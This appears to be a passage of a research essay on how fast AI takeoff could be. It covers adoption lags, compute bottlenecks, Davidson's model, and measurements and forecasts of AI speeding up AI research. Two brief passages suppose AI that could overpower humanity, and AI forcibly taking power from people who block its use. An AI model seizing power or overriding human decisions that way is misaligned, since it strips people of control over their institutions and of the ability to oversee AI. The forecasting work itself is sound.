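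Large firms are ahead. Using the bureau's October data, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February, against 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things, as a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) shows for late 2025:

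| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI | 41% |
| Workforce at firms that use generative AI | 54% |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% |

None of these measures how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The Census Bureau found similar results between November 2025 and February 2026, when 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed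 their headcount in the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

Reorganisation seems to distinguish the firms that save labour from the rest. The Census Bureau's latest AI questions cover 15 business functions, from finance to customer service, and ask about training, changes to workflows and new technology (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report that employment had fallen. Use of AI in individual workers' tasks made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for those two factors. This is a correlation, and a firm that wanted to cut staff anyway might also invest in AI. The paper also finds that most firms that use AI do so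 only narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer functions.

These surveys are good evidence that most firms use AI without having reorganised around it. However, they don't separate AI that firms are slow to use from AI that couldn't yet do the work, so they are poor evidence about the length of the lag. Davidson's model would also predict small effects on employment if AI could readily automate only a few per cent of tasks. Measuring the lag would require the date when AI became able to do a particular task and the date when most firms let it, and nobody has collected these dates across the economy.

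### How lags stretch or compress takeoff

A long lag needn't mean a long takeoff, because the realised interval between 20% and 100% automation is the modelled interval plus the lag at 100% minus the lag at 20%. If the modelled interval is about three years, which is Davidson's median, and AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in year 0, then it can readily automate all tasks in about year 3.

| Lag for the first 20% of tasks | Lag for the last tasks | AI does 20% | AI does 100% | Realised interval |
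|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | year 0 | year 3 | 3 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | year 5 | year 8 | 3 years |
| 4 years | 1 year | year 4 | year 4 | none |
| 1 year | 6 years | year 1 | year 9 | 8 years |

If firms need four years to install early AI but only one to install AI that can do everything, the whole change arrives in year 4. Most firms would still be adapting their work to the early systems when much better ones made the effort unnecessary. If simple office tasks take one year and the last tasks take six, perhaps because they involve courts, hospitals or dangerous machinery, takeoff lasts eight years.

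The realised interval can't be negative, because an AI that does every task also does the first fifth. If the arithmetic gives a number below zero, the late systems have overtaken the early ones and the interval is zero. Davidson considers a different gap more important for safety. It runs from the date when AI actually adds about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, his equivalent of 20% automation, to the date when AI could overpower humanity if it tried. He expects this gap to be many years shorter than his model predicts, and perhaps negative.

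Suppose AI becomes that dangerous around the time it can readily automate everything. The gap is then the modelled interval minus the lag at 20%. With a modelled interval of three years and a lag of four, the gap is minus one year, so the dangerous systems exist a year before AI does a fifth of the world's cognitive work. A government that waited for large economic effects to act would be too late, even though the modelled rise in capabilities had taken three years. Slow adoption is less reassuring than it seems, because it delays the evidence that AI is powerful but may not delay the development of powerful AI.

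### Why a smaller gap can't imitate a delay

Slow adoption of AI within AI research would also lengthen the modelled takeoff. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research shortens takeoff from about twelve years to five, so takeoff would still last about twelve years if research organisations adopted AI too slowly to get any of that help.

The smaller gap that Davidson uses to allow for awkward reorganisation doesn't capture the effect of a delay. The external reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the two can lead to very different dynamics. Davidson thinks software progress may become faster and faster around the time of AGI. But growth can't accelerate without limit if there is a fixed delay, however short, between developing a system and using it, because each advance would have to start contributing to the next after an ever shorter time.

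Suppose the first doubling of effective compute takes 12 months, the next takes 6, the next 3, and so on. Any number of doublings then fits into 24 months. Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is about 13 doublings, so crossing it takes almost exactly 24 months. Now suppose researchers need two months to put each new generation of AI to work before it can speed up the next doubling. The doublings then take 14, 8, 5 months and so on, but never less than two. Crossing the gap takes about 50 months, and growth can't exceed six doublings a year.

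Without the delay, halving the gap to two orders of magnitude barely shortens the crossing, which still takes nearly 24 months because the first few doublings take up almost all the time. A delay that stays at two months makes the crossing much longer, but one that halved with every doubling would add only about four months in total. The result therefore depends on whether the delay shrinks towards zero, as the reviewer pointed out.

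The reviewer found it plausible that delays such as rearranging workflows would shrink in this way as AI approached human level, but wanted Davidson to state and defend the assumption or include the delays in the model. Davidson did allow for some delays when he adjusted the model's results by judgement. He made takeoff about 30% longer in general to account for slow adoption in AI research, the time people need to move to other work, and laborious tasks such as gathering data. He also raised the chance of a takeoff of less than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI progress might jump. His median stayed at about three years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20.

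### Whether later lags will be shorter

Davidson expects short lags in AI laboratories and chip design, where lags matter most to his model, because that work doesn't face the public. The reviewer agreed that AI research probably has fewer workflow bottlenecks than other work, and thought the AI industry might be better placed than any other to remove them. The rapid growth in AI use by OpenAI's researchers supports this. The Full Takeoff Model does include one hardware delay, between research on better chips and their production, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones.

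But short lags can still matter when progress is fast. Developers in He's study kept getting better at using AI for at least nine months, at a firm with conditions much like an AI laboratory's. If new generations of AI arrived every two months, people wouldn't have time to learn to use one before the next replaced it. This limit would weaken as AI took over directing the research.

Davidson also argues that competition will shorten delays in strategically important fields, because a firm or country that adopts AI late may lose to one that adopts it early. Employers are already pressing their staff to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify has made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of all its employees, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. But firms can also lose by moving too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the self-driving companies Cruise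 and Uber took more risks than Waymo and had worse safety records. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where customers can see failures and regulators can act on them, the more careful firm may win, in which case competition gives firms no reason to adopt AI sooner.

Davidson's most important reply is that later AI could do the integration work itself. Much of that work is cognitive, such as writing the software that connects the insurer's systems, drafting the new procedures, planning the change and training the staff. An AI that can do all cognitive tasks can do this work at any hour and in every firm at once. It might also need less integration, because it could use the same software and read the same emails as the employee it replaced. Electrification took 40 years, but electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so that period is a weak guide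 to the lag for such an AI. It is a better guide for AI that can do only a fifth of tasks and needs people to fit it in.

This argument supports the case where a four-year lag falls to one year. It is strongest for office work in competitive industries, where most of the delay is planning, programming and training. It is weaker where the delay comes from waiting for something that more thinking can't speed up, such as a patient's response to a drug over two years, or from needing permission. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which continues although the cars are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In both cases people are withholding permission from systems that can already do some of the work. Davidson notes that AI well beyond human ability might also shorten the lag by forcibly taking power from the people who impose such obstacles.

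The last tasks also affect the realised interval disproportionately, because it doesn't end until AI does everything. If 95% of cognitive work passed to AI within two years and the law kept judges human for another thirty, the realised interval would be more than thirty years, though most people would have experienced a two-year takeoff. A forecaster who wants to know how suddenly the economy will change should therefore measure the interval to 80% or 90% of tasks. Those tasks are more likely to be in firms that are free to reorganise, and their lags are more likely to shrink as AI improves.

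## How the objections combine, and whether AI research can remove the constraints

Forecasters can't just add up the delays from the five objections, because some constraints act at the same time and AI may do part of the work of overcoming them. Much of the disagreement about the length of takeoff comes from different views on how much of that work AI can do, and how early.

### Constraints side by side and in sequence

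Suppose that going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take three years if compute were the only constraint, two years if data were, and four years if the only constraint were that firms take longer to hand over the last tasks than the first. If developers and firms can work on all three constraints at once, the interval is four years, the length of the longest. If they have to work on them one after another, it is nine. The actual interval is probably in between. Developers can buy chips and collect data at the same time, but an insurer can't finish redesigning its claims department around an AI that doesn't exist yet. If firms can start the handover only when compute and data are both in place, the interval is seven years.

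If the constraints run in parallel, getting the data in half the time doesn't shorten the interval, because integration still takes four years. Cutting integration to one year shortens the interval only to three years, the time compute takes. If the constraints run in sequence, each year saved on any of them shortens the interval by a year. A critic can therefore be right about how long a constraint lasts but wrong that it changes the forecast.

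Uncertainty about how long each constraint lasts increases the average length of takeoff, even when the constraints overlap completely. Suppose there are three independent constraints, each equally likely to last one year or five. Each lasts three years on average, but takeoff lasts one year only if all three constraints do, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it lasts five years, so the average is 4.5 years.

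These sums treat the lengths as fixed, which is the main point in dispute. Davidson expects the other constraints to shrink as AI improves, because AI will collect data, write software and plan the reorganisation of firms. Many critics expect them to take just as long, because people have to wait for a court ruling, a patient's recovery or a new chip factory however much cognitive work AI can do. Both can be partly right, since most constraints involve both work and waiting. The invented figures below show how the mixture matters.

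| Constraint | Years now | If AI does the work ten times faster | If the work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (2 years of work, 1 of waiting) | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Data (1.5 of work, 0.5 of waiting) | 2 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Integration (2 of work, 2 of waiting) | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| All three side by side | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| All three in sequence | 9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

A tenfold speed-up roughly halves the interval either way, and any further speed-up barely shortens it. The table also overstates AI's effect by assuming the tenfold speed from the start, when AI can do only a fifth of the tasks.

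### What AI adds when it can do part of the work

Davidson has a formula for the help AI gives before it can do everything. If AI has automated a share x of the tasks in research, the output of research rises by a factor that lies between two limits:

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The lower limit comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over half the tasks and keeps up with what people used to do on them, people have twice as much time for each of the others, and output doubles. Any further gain comes from AI doing far more on its half than people did. That extra work is worth less and less if people can't increase their work on the other half as fast.

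The size of the difference depends on ρ, the exponent in the formula economists use to combine inputs. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, while the study of software releases by Demirer and colleagues puts it at about −3. The power in the upper limit is 1 + 1/(−ρ), which is 3 with Davidson's value and about 4/3 with the value from Demirer and colleagues.

| Share of tasks automated | Least gain | Most gain, ρ = −0.5 | Most gain, ρ = −3 |
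|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× | 2.5× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× | 6.3× |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× | 22× |
| 99% | 100× | 1,000,000× | 460× |

Output reaches the upper limit only with an unlimited supply of AI. With half the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, output rises 4.6-fold if AI does ten times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, and 6.6-fold if it does a hundred times as much.

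Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. People limit output as long as even a few tasks are left to them, and stop limiting it once AI can do every task. If people still have to do 5% of the work, unlimited AI can raise output at most 8,000-fold on Davidson's setting, a limit that would hardly matter, but only 54-fold on the harsher one. A task also isn't fully automated if a person checks every result, so unreliable AI keeps x lower than a list of its abilities would imply.

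The gain is also largest at first. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so progress slows again unless AI takes over more tasks or more computing power becomes available. Some inputs also aren't labour, human or AI. In the Full Takeoff Model, only machinery can do a fixed share of tasks. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the same role as machinery.

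### Whether experiments run out of computing power

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which algorithms work. An AI company could have millions of automated researchers with ideas and still lack the chips to test them. Epoch AI raised this as an objection to a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson sets out and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

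Epoch AI applied the economists' formula with two inputs, thinking and computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, then even unlimited thinking can speed up software progress only to a ceiling:

maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research, so Epoch AI borrowed a value of −0.4 from a study of workers and equipment in American manufacturing. With that value, the ceiling is about six times today's pace. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

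| ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.5 | 4× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no limit |

Davidson thinks the ceiling is much higher in AI research than in a washing machine factory. Economists have usually estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also find values closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI might invent such methods in days or weeks. The estimates also leave out the effect of making workers smarter, since they only cover adding more of them. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one.

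Davidson also argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those a company can run. Davidson replies that progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

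That reply is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. It is weaker evidence about experiments done with no growth in computing power, because computing power grew a lot over the past decade. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions gained most of their advantage at large scale, so small experiments are a worse guide to what will work in a large run.

Davidson's own guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing power makes little difference until AI supplies roughly 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year on fixed hardware.

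Even a low ceiling would allow a fairly quick takeoff if AI reached it early. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, software adds about 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. If research sped up to a ceiling of six times that pace, it would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in about ten months. With a ceiling of two, it would take about two and a half years. These times don't include any slowdown from ideas becoming harder to find. AI also can't reach either ceiling until it does nearly all the thinking in research, so the early part of takeoff would be slower.

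### Constraints inside the laboratories and outside them

A shortage of chips for experiments affects the AI companies themselves, so it slows the feedback from better AI to faster research. The same is true if researchers have to check all of AI's code, or if AI can't learn research taste because few people have recorded how they choose experiments. Constraints like these lengthen the modelled interval. Hospital regulators, customers who guard their records and laws that reserve decisions for human judges mostly hold back the use of AI elsewhere, so they lengthen the realised interval while capabilities keep growing at the companies.

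AI research could remove some constraints only in part. AI can help design better chips, but somebody has to make them, and Davidson mentions that AGI might arrive before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware. Customers' spending on AI also pays for larger training runs, but this link is weak in the Full Takeoff Model. If AI raised the growth of the world economy from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run would grow four percentage points faster, on top of roughly 22% a year once that run has its full share of the world's chips. Slow adoption would matter more if it discouraged investors, but the model can't represent that.

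AI companies have so far found customers quickly. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a very fast takeoff. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the revenue of leading laboratories was 80% of the scenario's figure when the group first checked its predictions, and later passed it. At that first check, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as the group had predicted. Revenue from customers therefore supported the forecast more than the effect of AI on the laboratories' own research did.

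### Two attempts to correct the 2023 forecast

Davidson's own corrections make takeoff about 30% longer in general and add ten percentage points to the probability that it takes less than a year. Together, they nearly cancel in the middle of the distribution and stretch it at both ends.

| Percentile | All tasks: model | All tasks: Davidson's view | Research tasks: model | Research tasks: Davidson's view |
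|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

"Research tasks" are tasks in hardware and software research. Davidson allowed for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution.

The sceptic who reviewed the report in late 2023 changed one of the model's inputs instead. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The model accounts for this by raising research effort to a power. Davidson's best guess for the power is 0.7, so a hundred times the effort gives 25 times the progress. The sceptic pointed out that a study by Tamay Besiroglu, which Davidson had cited, estimated the power at between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, a hundred times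 the effort gives only 1.6 times the progress. With Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.1 moved the model's forecast of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

Kokotajlo objected that the delay was smaller on other settings, at two years with the model's aggressive inputs and three with his own. The sceptic accepted that "five years" applied only to the best-guess inputs, but noted that the aggressive inputs bring full automation by 2027, which explains the smaller delay. Kokotajlo also doubted the sceptic's reasons for thinking AI research unusually wasteful, since rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work in many industries.

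The later date for full automation in the re-run doesn't necessarily mean a longer takeoff. The re-run also applies to AI a penalty meant for adding people, and AI may work differently. If AI-written code lets a researcher finish projects twice as fast, nobody new has joined the project, so there is no extra duplication. A reader of the review added that copies of one AI can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. The power for AI labour could therefore be well above 0.1, though copies of one model might also all have the same bad idea. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, this input was the third most important for the length of takeoff.

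### How much of the research AI already does

Until 2026, forecasters had to guess how much AI was helping to build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish figures on this, on how well people oversee AI agents, and on where computing power goes.

Anthropic's measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated with staff on more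 than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

"Led" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If that 26% were fully automated, Davidson's formula would give a research speed-up of 1.35 to 2.5 times. The need for supervision lowers the true figure, and help with the collaborative work raises it.

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of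 Epoch AI's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The rate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR did not rule out either explanation.

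METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. That is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic gained a one-off boost from reasoning training in that period. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a summary of the work, Lorica describes the team as confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

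Outsiders can't retrace most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. However, Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report said that the speed-up from AI hadn't yet reached a factor of two, while the private version put the company's central estimate just below two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

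A speed-up of this size already conflicts with the most pessimistic estimates of the bottleneck. Hardware and software each account for roughly half of the growth in effective compute, according to Epoch AI's recent figures. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times faster without adding any chips, software progress must have become about 2.3 times faster. That is above the ceiling of 2 for ρ = −1, and far above the ceiling of 1.26 for ρ = −3. It does not conflict with Epoch AI's value of −0.4, which allows up to a sixfold speed-up.

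### Whether the gains are in work that is easy to check

Most of the measured gains are in checkable work. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the index behind it combines benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are nearly always "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", in the words of the newsletter Understanding AI. The longest projects that agents have completed fit the same description. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a very large game to another system, each of which would take a person weeks or months. A C compiler has an unusually clear test, since a programmer can compile existing programs with it and see whether they work.

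Some AI research is easy to check. A researcher who changes an optimiser can see within hours whether a small model's loss falls. It is harder to score a decision about which of a hundred ideas should get a month of a company's chips, and OpenAI's agents have done much better at monitoring training runs than at more open-ended jobs. Anthropic's index is the best evidence of wider progress, because it samples from everything that staff do instead of from tasks that could be turned into a test. In that index, Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it, but the remaining three-quarters may be the part that is hard to check.

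### The AI Futures Project's change of forecast

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days later. The group had already made smaller revisions that year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly and began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody could say what time horizon an automated coder would need.

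The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The new estimate put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

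All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the people were the best in the world. They reached this view by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
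| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the model must also match their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Most of the other methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which tends to make their estimates conservative. However, staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

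The methods are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest single influence, and another row extends Anthropic's own index, so much of the table rests on evidence from one company over about a year. The forecasters also say they haven't worked out why their earlier model underestimated the speed-up in August by so much. That error makes the model a weak guide to what follows.

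Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That capability is close to the end of Davidson's modelled interval. Nobody has dated the beginning, but if AI could first readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2026, an arrival before 2028 would make the whole interval shorter than two years. The forecast assumes that AI research will remove the remaining constraints on other work almost as soon as that research is automated.

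### What each side expects to see next

Forecasters who think AI will remove the constraints expect the speed-up to keep growing. According to Lorica's summary, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This view can be tested with Anthropic's index, which tracks the share of work that Claude leads. If that share keeps rising along an S-shaped curve at its February to August 2026 pace, it passes 90% by about February 2027. If it levels off at a third or a half, that would suggest Claude had taken over the checkable work but could not take over the rest. Someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck would expect Claude to lead nearly all the work while progress stays at two or three times its old rate.

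If AI's help explains the acceleration, the figure for all developers should climb from 1.4 as other companies' agents improve. If Anthropic's result instead came from a late start on reasoning training or from quirks in its benchmark scores, its rate should fall towards everyone else's.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) how likely AI progress was to become three times faster. Both groups expected little acceleration in the supply of physical compute and more in the techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at day-long research tasks in an existing benchmark, because many of them already expected that by 2027. They gave more weight to a hypothetical result in which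 AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Even given that result, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20.5%, and the superforecasters' was 18%.
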